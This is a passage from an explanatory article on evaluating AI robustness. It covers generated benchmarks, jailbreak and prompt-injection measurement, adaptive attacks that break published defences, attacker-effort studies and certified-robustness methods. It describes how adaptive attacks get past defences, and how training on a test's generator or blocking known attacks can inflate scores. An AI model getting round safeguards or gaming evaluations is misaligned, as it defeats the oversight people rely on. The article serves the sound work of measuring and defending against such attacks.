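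Finally, the theorem assumes that each round samples the distribution it is meant to measure. In RefusalBench, that distribution depends on the four models that write and check the items. DeepSeek-R1's edits passed the checks most often and Nova-Pro's least often. If a company withdraws one of the models, the maintainers have to replace it, and the items may become easier or harder even though the 176 instructions stay the same.

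### Invalid items and biased generators

Generated items can also be wrong. An expert checked 180 items from each version of RefusalBench and rejected about 7% of the single-passage items and 12% of the multi-passage ones, though all four models had approved them. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the models may miss the same kinds of errors. Adding more items makes the score more precise but doesn't remove this kind of error.

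The checks caught some individual biases. On average, models approved 91.0% of their own single-passage edits but 82.1% of other models' edits. Claude 4 Sonnet was an exception, approving 75.7% of its own edits while the other models approved 97.3% of them. Some pairs of checkers agreed about as often as they would by chance (a kappa of 0.061). Requiring all four to agree removes many bad items, but it probably also removes valid ones that are too subtle for one of the checkers. Models wrote explicit contradictions much more easily than ambiguous passages, so some types of flaw had fewer items than others in the ten-passage version.

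A faulty template can produce the same mistake many times. If the pencil template has no condition on the numbers, it can generate a problem in which Lena buys 2 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 10. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten random items from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. If 5% of a template's items are faulty, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time.

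Islam and colleagues had experts solve a random tenth of their generated problems, and found errors in 3% of the machine learning problems and none of those from the two finance benchmarks. The experts also examined problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, since a faulty answer key often makes a strong model's correct answer look like a mistake. The time they spent suggests they solved at most about 150 finance problems, so the true error rate in finance could still be about 2%, even though they found no errors in the random sample.

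Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and both then took the tests, which also creates a possible conflict of interest. If Claude misunderstands a concept, it may reject a correct question about it, and that question can't count against Claude. Using different models to build and take the test would avoid this, but few developers would accept a test that excludes the leading models.

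### Training on the generator

The main objection to generated tests is that developers can train models on the generator's output. The GSM-Symbolic templates are public, so a developer could generate a million problems from them and train a model on those. Every problem in the next test would be new, but the model would already have trained on problems from the same templates.

Muhamed and colleagues reply that this is different from memorizing answers, because the model still has to apply what it learned to new questions and documents. That is a good reply when the generator covers the whole skill. A model that can solve the pencil problem with any numbers has learned that piece of arithmetic, however it learned it. The reply is weaker when the generator's tests share patterns. If the four models usually put contradictory figures in neighbouring sentences, the model being tested can learn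 to check neighbouring sentences and still miss a contradiction between two separate documents.

Zhang and colleagues tried such training on CIFAR-10, using one set of images from their generator, and then generated new images against the trained classifier. Its FMR was 78.6%, compared with 57.8% for an ordinary classifier. It classified about 69% of its perturbed images correctly, against 55% for the ordinary one, but its accuracy on the original photos fell from 95.4% to 87.4%. They emphasise that training didn't fully protect the classifier. We also can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain in FMR was general robustness, because the same generator made the training and test images. Testing the classifier with one of the other four generators would give a better idea.

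Maintainers could also keep part of the generator secret. For example, they could publish 140 of the 176 editing instructions in RefusalBench and test models on all 176. If a model gains 20 points on the published types of edit and 18 on the secret ones, it has probably learned to recognise flawed documents, but if it gains only 2 on the secret ones, it has mostly learned the published patterns. The secret types need to differ enough from the published ones, because leaked questions can raise scores on unleaked questions of the same kind, as happened with the MuSR stories.

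Replacing the generator from time to time would also make training on its tests less useful. But the old and new scores would no longer share the fixed specification that made them comparable, so maintainers would need to run the same anchor models on both generators to link the scores.

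## Tests by attackers who adapt to the model

An attacker looks for whatever a particular model gets wrong and tries something else when an attempt fails, whereas a generator with a fixed specification gives every model the same kinds of item. Research on language models has concentrated on two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page, so that the model does something its user didn't ask for. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases on which an attack works.

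### Why a published list of attacks goes stale

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define robustness to attack by the worst case:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

Here x is the original input, f is the model, C(x) contains every altered input the attacker may use, and d measures how much the output changes. Nobody can try everything in C(x), so a list of attacks gives only a lower bound on the damage. If developers train a model on the list, the damage from those attacks may fall to almost nothing while the worst case stays the same. (Some methods give guarantees that hold for every attack in a class, but they scale badly to large language models.)

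*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of R2D2, a model trained against one automated attack. It also resisted other attacks that aimed at the same output, but remained vulnerable to one that worked differently. Something similar may have happened with commercial models. In 2023, researchers published attacks that worked even on the largest of them, and some companies soon updated their models to resist them. Schwinn and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the models became more robust or the companies only blocked the known attacks.

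An adaptive attack, designed or optimised against the particular system under test, is a better check than a fixed dataset. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports such attacks on 12 published defences, using both automated search and human attackers. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

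*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. On the model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive one 41.8%, averaged across defences. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks. The researchers used 40 cases they already knew to be vulnerable, so these rates don't measure how often attacks succeed in general, and the margin of error for a single defence is about 15 points.

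The attacks in the two papers targeted different defences, on different cases, with different amounts of effort, so the results don't show that defences improved between 2025 and 2026. An adaptive attack can show that a defence is weak, but its success rate also depends on the attacker.

### The same attacks on successive versions

A fixed set of attacks at least gives every version of a model the same test. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, used this approach on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and later extended the study to models as recent as Qwen3. They tested three things:

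- *Misclassification.* The models did five standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The instruction, the question or the worked examples contained small changes meant to cause mistakes. These came from two published collections, PromptBench and AdvGLUE.
- *Jailbreaks.* Three automated attacks tried to get answers to forbidden questions, and GPT-4 judged the responses.
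- *Hallucination.* The models had to choose between a correct answer and a false one that a smaller model had written.

For the first two, they compared the score on ordinary inputs (the clean score) with the score under attack, and calculated

drop rate = (clean score − score under attack) / clean score

For jailbreaks, the score is the share of requests the model refuses. The table gives two of the misclassification results, both with altered instructions. The GPT-4 models were also given three worked examples.

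| Model version | Task | Clean score | Score under attack | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Film reviews | 87.4% | 55.6% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Film reviews | 18.9% | 3.8% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | Film reviews | 74.2% | 43.0% | 42% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Whether one sentence implies another | 87.1% | 87.7% | −1% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Same | 83.7% | 82.7% | 1% |
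| GPT-4, January 2024 | Same | 85.9% | 85.0% | 1% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | Same | 68.5% | 65.2% | 5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that updates did not reliably make models more robust. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the worst of the three versions tested at classification but the best at resisting jailbreaks. The latest GPT-4o version tested mostly resisted jailbreaks better than earlier ones but did no better at classification. Results for Llama and Qwen were also mixed, and larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

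Some of the apparent losses of robustness were losses of ordinary accuracy. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 scored about 20 points lower under attack than the January version, but it had also lost 17 points on unaltered inputs. GPT-3.5 scored 18.9% on a question with two possible answers, which is much worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues found that this version often failed to answer in the required format, so its score is a poor measure of how well it understood the reviews.

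The drop rate has the same weakness as FMR, the score for perturbed images, because it also divides by the score on ordinary inputs. Newer versions of the smallest Qwen models resisted jailbreaks better than older ones, but their drop rates were higher because they also refused more of the plain harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues suspected that safety training had harmed the other skills, and tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. The fine-tuned model refused 81% of plain harmful requests, up from 31%, and resisted all three jailbreak attacks better. But its accuracy on film reviews fell from 84% to 52%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell on two of the other four tasks and rose from very low levels on the remaining two. The experiment shows that safety training can harm other skills, but it used only one model and one dataset, so it can't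 establish what happened inside OpenAI.

Liu and colleagues also ran the classification tests every week from late January 2024. GPT-3.5's scores changed abruptly in mid-February, when OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. A tester who recorded only the name would have thought a single model had changed.

Failures on a fixed attack set are more informative than successes. PromptBench and AdvGLUE contain attacks that researchers developed using older or smaller models. A new model that still fails on them has a real weakness, because nobody designed them for that model. If it passes, it may be more robust, its training data may have included the attacks, or the attacks may exploit faults that only the older models had. Liu and colleagues think overlap with the training data is unlikely, but they can't check this for models whose training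 data is secret.

The jailbreak tests were less rigid because the automated attacks revise their prompts in response to the target model, although the attack procedure stayed fixed. Developers can still prepare for a well-known procedure, and Liu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did so for GPT-4o.

### Dynabench

Dynabench, a platform that researchers at Facebook launched in 2020, relies on people to find a model's mistakes. It works in rounds:

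1. A person writes an item that is meant to fool the current model.
2. The model answers immediately, so the person can revise the item and try again.
3. Other people check that the model's answer really is wrong.
4. The organisers collect the items that fooled the model, and use them to test and train new models. One of these becomes the target in the next round.

The items from each round therefore depend on the model that people were trying to fool. Suppose models A and B are both right on 90% of ordinary items, and half of B's mistakes are also mistakes of A. If the organisers keep only items that A got wrong, A scores 0% on them by construction, while B scores about 50%. If B were the target, the scores would be reversed, even though the two models are equally accurate on ordinary items. Selecting items this way also puts models that resemble the target at a disadvantage.

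The same problem affects comparisons between rounds. If a third model scores 60% on the first round's items and 45% on the second's, the second target may have been stronger, so that only harder items fooled it, or it may have had different weaknesses. The organisers could also report the share of attempts that fool each target. This avoids scoring models on items selected against another model, but the share will rise as the writers get better at fooling models. The theory of dynamic benchmarks shows that extra rounds can also stop improving models.

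Programs can now do some of the searching for a model's weaknesses. In *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, Wong describes a method that generates new test data in response to a model's behaviour to find weaknesses that existing benchmarks may not cover. He also warns that as models become safer, tests must involve more dangerous material, which may exclude academic researchers from this work.

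### Attacker effort

If attackers eventually break every system, the success rate no longer distinguishes between systems, but the effort required still can. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. The institute found one for every system it had tested. Getting answers about biological misuse took 10 minutes for the first of two leading systems released six months apart and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

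The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology), described this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But AISI identifies the systems only as two leading ones, and two systems can't establish a trend. Judging by other AISI results that its red-team leader presented in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the choice of company or type of request can make almost as much difference as those six months.

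| What differs | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems, released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 |
| Type of request: other harmful content or biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Company, with each one's latest model | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

Davies explains that a new model can look very robust in its developer's report, only for users to quickly find requests on which it is easy to jailbreak. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that progress has not been universal. It adds that a model's compliance may not reflect real risk, because the answers could be wrong or useless to a novice.

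Chance is another problem, because the count stops at the first success. If an attacker has the same small probability of success in every minute, and two systems are equally well defended, one search will still take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. If each of AISI's figures came from a single such search, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to 1,600. Using ten independent teams per system would narrow the interval to a factor of about 2.5 above or below the estimate.

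The way AISI's experts broke the two systems is better evidence of a real difference. They used a publicly known weakness to break the first, but they needed a new attack for the second. The 10 minutes therefore don't include the time somebody else spent finding the known weakness. If the new attack became public, other people might break the second system in 10 minutes too, until the company fixed it.

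The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has not published a second edition of the report. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May, AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This doesn't show that defences had weakened since the seven-hour result, because hacking and biological misuse are different types of request and the attackers' tools had also changed. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a count of expert hours doesn't include the work done by such a program.

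Measuring the cost of an attack in money can account for both people's work and computing. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models under identical conditions. The costs differed by more than a factor of a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, so that figure is only a lower limit. This means the measure can saturate too. If next year's models also withstand $14,000 worth of attacks, FAR.AI will have to spend more to find out whether they are more robust.

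AISI also examined whether more capable models are harder to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much companies invest in defences. The result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding about larger models, but its precision depends on the number of models compared. With 20 models, for example, an R² of 0.097 would not differ significantly from zero, and a true value above 0.4 would also be possible.

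### Separating better defences from better attackers

Attackers improve over time, so comparing last year's effort to break an old model with this year's effort to break a new one understates progress in defence. Having this year's attackers also attack the old model can correct for this. In an invented example, a team breaks model A in 2 hours in 2025, and a similar team breaks its successor, model B, in 4 hours in 2026. Model B seems twice as hard to break. But if the 2026 team can break model A in 1 hour, model B takes the same team four times as long.

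| | 2025 attackers | 2026 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Model B | Did not exist | 4 hours |

Attackers now break the same model four times as fast, and they need eight times as long for B as for A. The apparent doubling combines the two effects:

4 hours / 2 hours = (4 hours / 30 minutes) × (30 minutes / 2 hours) = 8 × ¼ = 2

If model B had also taken 30 minutes, defences would have looked four times worse in the raw figures, even though they had not changed.

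This works only if the 2026 team doesn't know how its predecessors broke model A. If it reuses their attack and breaks model A in 5 minutes, model B will seem 48 times as hard to break. The team's tools may also work much better against one type of defence than another, and then a single number can't describe the attackers' progress. Testers could check for this by keeping an unchanged copy of an automated attack from 2025 and running it on model B, which would fill the empty cell for at least one attacker. They also need access to the old model with its original filters and monitoring, since both affect how long an attack takes.

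### Making attack results comparable

Even results from the same year can be hard to compare. Beyer and colleagues note that jailbreak datasets commonly contain only 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use just 40 or 50 of them. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. When Beyer and colleagues tested a single attack on Llama 3.1 8B, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on technical choices such as the message format and the model's numerical precision. Removing the standard system message, the general instructions that come before a conversation, lowered it to 47%.

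Attack budgets also vary. A paper may report that a new attack works better than an old one without giving both the same number of attempts or the same computing time. Some attacks prepare one request carefully and try it once, while others try many and count any success. If each attempt works with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

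An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds on 63% of requests if the attacker can try 100 times. The same calculation applies to grading errors. If the program that judges the responses wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, a perfectly robust model will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts.

Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on about 5.3 million responses and found that success rates differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and up to 24 points for some models. Changing the judge can therefore make one model look safer than another. Schwinn and colleagues add that many judges are themselves commercial models, so an update to the judge can change the scores of unchanged models and distort comparisons over time.

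Beyer and colleagues propose that researchers:

- compare attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate;
- use larger datasets, avoid ad hoc subsets and report uncertainty;
- report single-attempt and many-attempt attacks separately;
- sample several responses under realistic settings, and not just the most probable one;
- use more than one judge and check some of the judgements by hand, for example 100 of them;
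- report how often a defence makes the model refuse harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak.

Attacks are expensive to run, and a small dataset is enough when the effect is large. If a defence is claimed to have an attack success rate near zero and an adaptive attack breaks it on 45 of 50 requests, there is no need to test another thousand. Small samples are a bigger problem for ranking two fairly good defences or tracking gradual changes from year to year.

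Schwinn and colleagues want to change the tests more fundamentally. In image recognition, testers could check an attack by removing all limits on how much it may change the image. An attacker who can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog should always succeed, so a failure means something is wrong with the test. There is no equally simple check for language models. Automated attacks often fail even on models without special defences, and people still find jailbreaks that programs miss. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

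Schwinn and colleagues suggest simpler attack goals whose success anyone can verify. For example, developers could train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to a particular hidden input. Testers would know that a successful attack exists, and they could check for the key without a judge. Schwinn and colleagues also propose testing each type of harm separately, keeping fixed versions of commercial models available to researchers for guaranteed periods, and running public leaderboards with standard attacks. They acknowledge that a model that is good at hiding a key may still be easy to jailbreak in practice, and that a deployed system has filters and monitoring that such a test would not cover.

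Standard attacks on a public leaderboard would become outdated, like other published attacks. Schwinn and colleagues still consider adaptive attacks crucial, but these are harder to repeat in the same way for every model. A leaderboard could report results for standard and adaptive attacks separately. Running the standard attacks at a fixed budget would show how resistance to known attacks changes, and running new attacks on both current and older models would show whether that resistance extends beyond known attacks.

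## Measures that need no labelled test set

Two approaches avoid having to write and label new test questions for every period. The first is a mathematical guarantee, which covers every possible attack of a certain kind, including attacks that nobody has invented. Attack results can show only that nobody has broken a model yet, because an attack that fails this year may succeed next year with better tools. The second approach is to estimate a model's accuracy from the unlabelled inputs it receives in use.

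### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for image classifiers. They turn an ordinary classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to many copies of it and returns the class that f gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution, and σ sets its strength. The procedure for one image is:

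1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Run f on another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit for the true probability of that class, p_A, with 99.9% confidence. Every other class then has a probability of at most p_B = 1 − p_A.
4. If p_A is one half or less, give no guarantee. Otherwise, calculate the certified radius:

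R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

g makes the same prediction for every image within a distance R of x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the inverse normal values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

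The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves too, but it still overlaps heavily with the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier, of all those that return class A with probability p_A around x, would be the easiest to fool. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and it still returns class A on the moved copies with probability

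Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

In the example, this is 63% when d is 1 and falls to 50% when d reaches 1.16, the point at which another class could win the vote.

A certificate from 2019 is still valid for the same smoothed model and the same image, apart from the 0.1% chance that the sampling gave too large a radius. Better attacks don't invalidate it, because the proof assumes nothing about f or about how the attacker found the change. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger region if p_A and p_B are all that is known about f.

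But the guarantee applies to one image at a time, so each new image needs a new calculation. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, which took 110 seconds each. At that speed, the 50,000 validation images would have taken about two months.

It also covers only a narrow kind of change. An ImageNet photo of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values. Nobody would notice if each were brightened by one step out of 255, but that moves the image a distance of 1.5, which is outside a radius of 1.16. Rain, fog or a tilted camera changes an image far more.

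The radius needs no label because it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. Cohen and colleagues needed labelled images to measure how often a prediction was both correct and certified. This share was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Certifying larger radii required stronger noise, which also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The classifiers used for the three radii scored 67%, 57% and 44% respectively on those images, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same type.

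Certified radii from different years are comparable only if the testers used the same settings. If the classifier f returns the same class for all 100,000 noisy copies of an input, the largest radius testers can certify is 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With a million copies, it is about 4.35σ, so an unchanged model could appear more robust just because the tester had enough computing power to run more copies.

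### Scores for a whole model

CLEVER, from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, applies to ordinary networks without added noise. It starts from the margin, the difference between the network's output for the predicted class, f_c(x), and its output for another class, f_j(x). If moving the image by one unit of distance can change the margin by at most L, an attacker has to move it by at least

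(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L

to reach class j. With a margin of 0.6 and an L of 2, for example, the attacker needs a distance of at least 0.3. The smallest such distance over all the other classes is a lower bound for the image, and a tester can average over many images to score a model.

Nobody can calculate L exactly for a large network, so CLEVER measures how steeply the margin changes at random points near the image, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope in that area.

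Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking means that you can't tell from a network's local slopes how easily its output can change. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to black or white. Its slope is zero at almost every point, so the estimate of L is near zero and the score is enormous. But a tiny change to a mid-grey pixel can change its rounded value from black to white.

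*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) handles steps that hide the slope by replacing them with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. The tester has to know which steps these are. A high score may therefore mean that the tester missed something, just as an attack may fail because the attacker missed something.

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, replaced the test set with an image generator:

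1. Choose a class at random and have the generator make an image of it. The chosen class serves as the label.
2. Run the classifier once, and record its confidence in the chosen class and in the strongest rival.
3. Multiply the difference by √(π/2), or about 1.25. If the classifier is wrong, the image scores zero.
4. Average the scores of, for example, 500 images.

An image with confidences of 80% and 15% scores 1.25 × 0.65 = 0.81. Li and colleagues present the average score as a certified lower bound on the average distance an attacker would have to move the generator's images to fool the classifier. For one of the larger classifiers, the method took 0.04 seconds per image, compared with 61 seconds for AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

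The claimed guarantee is doubtful because the score depends on the classifier's confidence. Suppose a developer multiplies the classifier's raw outputs by 100 before converting them into confidences that add up to 100%. Every prediction stays the same, and so does the amount an attacker must change an image to fool the classifier. But almost every confidence moves to 0% or 100%, so every correctly classified image now scores about 1.25, even if a tiny change would fool the classifier. A true lower bound couldn't rise like this. The proof limits the effect of shifting the generator's random inputs, then applies that limit to changes in the finished image.

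GREAT Score may still be useful for ranking models. Across 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, its ranking correlated at 0.66 with that of RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Li and colleagues raised this to 0.90 by adjusting the confidence scale to match the results of another attack, but the adjusted score is no longer independent of attacks. The correlation also depends heavily on how outputs are converted into confidences, ranging from −0.50 to 0.90 across the four methods they tried. On ImageNet the correlation was 0.8, but with only five models, a random order would do at least as well about 7% of the time.

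The method needs only a classifier's confidences, so outsiders can use it on closed systems. Li and colleagues used generated faces to test six online services that predict a person's gender from a photo. All six scored lower on faces with glasses. The researchers also attacked one service and found the same pattern. Its predictions withstood the attack for 66% of faces with glasses and 89% of faces without.

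A generator can produce unlimited new images, but they resemble its training data. Like other generated tests, GREAT Score needs anchor models whenever a tester replaces the generator.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Natural change is usually too large for certificates, but a tester can collect the new inputs themselves cheaply. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy on such inputs from the model's confidence:

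1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled examples from the original source that it hasn't trained on. Suppose it is right on 80%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 80% of these examples exceed, for example 0.7.
3. Run the model on the new, unlabelled inputs. If 65% of them exceed 0.7, predict an accuracy of 65%.

The confidences don't need to be accurate probabilities, because a model that is too confident everywhere gets a higher threshold. But the threshold has to remain valid on the new data, which can't be checked without labels.

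The estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on the replicated ImageNet images and similar natural variations, and by 4.9 points on artificially corrupted ImageNet photos. The errors were much larger when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of things, such as dog breeds missing from the model's training data. The average error rose from 4.2 points for familiar kinds to 11.4 for new ones in one such test with living things, and from 10.3 to 18.3 in another with objects. Four competing methods had even larger errors on the new kinds.

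Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every shift. The same inputs can be compatible with different right answers, and without labels nobody can tell which answers apply. For example, if India replaces China as the most populated country, an unchanged model asked "Which country has the most people?" will still answer "China" with the same confidence, so the method would report no loss of accuracy. Every estimate of this kind therefore depends on an assumption about how the world has changed.

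Garg and colleagues show when the threshold works in a simplified model, where the classifier uses one feature that always indicates the right class and one that is only sometimes reliable. The threshold still gives the right accuracy if the unreliable feature becomes less reliable, but it overestimates accuracy if the examples also become less clear-cut on the reliable feature.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

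Another clue is how often different models give the same answer, which a tester can measure without knowing whether the answer is right. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, build on the straight line that often relates models' accuracies on two test sets after conversion with Φ⁻¹:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

They found that when this line fits well, the rate at which two neural networks agree follows nearly the same line. The tester can therefore estimate a and b from agreement alone, then insert each model's known accuracy on the old data.

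For the replicated CIFAR-10 images, agreement gave a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. These values predict that a model with 95% accuracy on the old images will have 88.6% on the new ones. The line through the real accuracies gives 87.9%. A refined version of the method also uses each model's own agreement with the others, and needs at least three models. Baek and colleagues compared it with the confidence threshold on hundreds of networks. The table gives the average errors in percentage points and R², which measures how closely the agreement rates follow a line (1 is a perfect fit).

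| New data | Error from confidence threshold | Error from agreement | R² of the agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.997 |
| Another replication of CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.996 |
| Replicated ImageNet | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.995 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 11.9 | 5.5 | 0.226 |
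| Wildlife photos from camera traps | 12.1 | 5.0 | 0.424 |

An advantage of agreement is that a tester can sometimes see, without labels, that its estimates will be poor. On the tissue and wildlife images, where both methods did badly, the agreement rates didn't follow a line. But this check doesn't catch every error. On the second replication of CIFAR-10, agreement followed an almost perfect line, but with a different slope from accuracy. For a model with 95% accuracy on the old images, the agreement line predicts 87.6% on the new ones, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

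The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, not for other classifiers such as random forests. Baek and colleagues don't know why, and they don't claim that the pattern always holds. A tester with only one model can use versions saved at different stages of its training, an approach that gave average errors of 2.2 points on the replicated CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on the replicated ImageNet.

Estimates with errors of one to five points can reveal a collapse in accuracy but cannot track gradual change. A model that loses two points a year could easily appear to improve. The estimates also describe accuracy only on the inputs that arrive, so a fall may mean that this year's inputs are harder.

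### Language models

Guarantees have been difficult to extend to language models. A little noise changes a pixel's colour slightly, but there is no equivalent for words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adds that a chat system's built-in instructions and formatting have to stay unchanged, and proposes removing random parts of the input instead of adding noise. Certificates based on removal usually cover a limited number of altered words or tokens, so they would not apply if an attacker rewrote the whole request.

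SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal certificate. If each altered copy fails to cause a jailbreak with probability α, the defence works with probability

Σ (N choose t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, with t running from N/2 (rounded up) to N

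With ten copies and an α of 0.8, this is 99.4%. To calculate α, the certificate assumes that the attacker's added text stops working completely once at least k of its characters change.

According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this assumption rarely holds in practice. In tests with two well-known attacks, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes, and uses data on attacks to make the bounds realistic. This weaker assumption fits known attacks better, but it loses the main advantage of Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, because ε could be too low for a new attack that survives more changes.

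*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences and introduces one that works on closed models and reportedly resists adaptive attacks. Guarantees for such defences apply to the model together with the procedure around it, so they don't measure how robust the model is without that procedure.

The two methods of estimating accuracy have had some success on text, but with older models and simpler tasks. Garg and colleagues' threshold was off by only 1.6 points on Amazon reviews, using DistilBERT, a small language model trained to choose from a fixed list of ratings. A chatbot, by contrast, writes its answers freely, so two correct answers may share hardly any words. A person or another model has to decide whether they agree, and errors in that judgement distort the estimate. Confidence scores are also often unavailable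 for closed models.

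## Placing scores from different tests on one scale

A labelled test can detect smaller changes than an estimate from unlabelled inputs, but its scores stop being comparable once its items change. Apart from chance, a new model's score on a new test can differ from an old model's score on an old test for three reasons, which add up on a suitable scale:

new score − old score = gain in the model − added difficulty of the test + effect of changes in procedure

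When a new model's score on a new version of a test differs from an old model's score on the old version, the cause may be the model, the difficulty of the items or the procedure, which includes the prompt, the software that runs the model and the grading. The two scores alone can't separate these causes. Anchors, which are items or models that appear in both versions, can separate them by holding something constant. Under the old procedure, running the old model on the new items isolates the added difficulty, and running the new model on the old items isolates the gain in the model.

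Testers can isolate a change in grading by keeping a set of old answers and grading them again. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested this on language models used as judges to grade essays. Moving to a newer version of the same judge shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and regrading the same 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts the researchers found. Averaging repeated grades from one judge made its scores more stable but no more accurate. One version became unavailable during the study, which is a good reason to save a judge's grades along with the old answers.

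Published scores are poor anchors unless the tests were run with the same procedure. A different prompt alone can move a score enough to look like a large change in difficulty, as with DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K.

### Linking two tests through a shared model

Linking means converting scores from different tests to one scale. Suppose model A scores 80% on the old test and 55% on the new one. Model B, released later, scores 70% on the new test and never took the old one. Adding the 25-point difference between A's scores to B's score would put B at 95% on the old test. That estimate is too high, because the same change in difficulty changes a score by fewer points when the score is near 100%.

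The log-odds scale corrects for this by replacing a score p with ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 1.39.

1. A's log-odds are 1.39 on the old test and 0.20 on the new one, so the new test is harder by 1.19.
2. B's log-odds on the new test are 0.85. On the old test they would have been 0.85 + 1.19 = 2.04.
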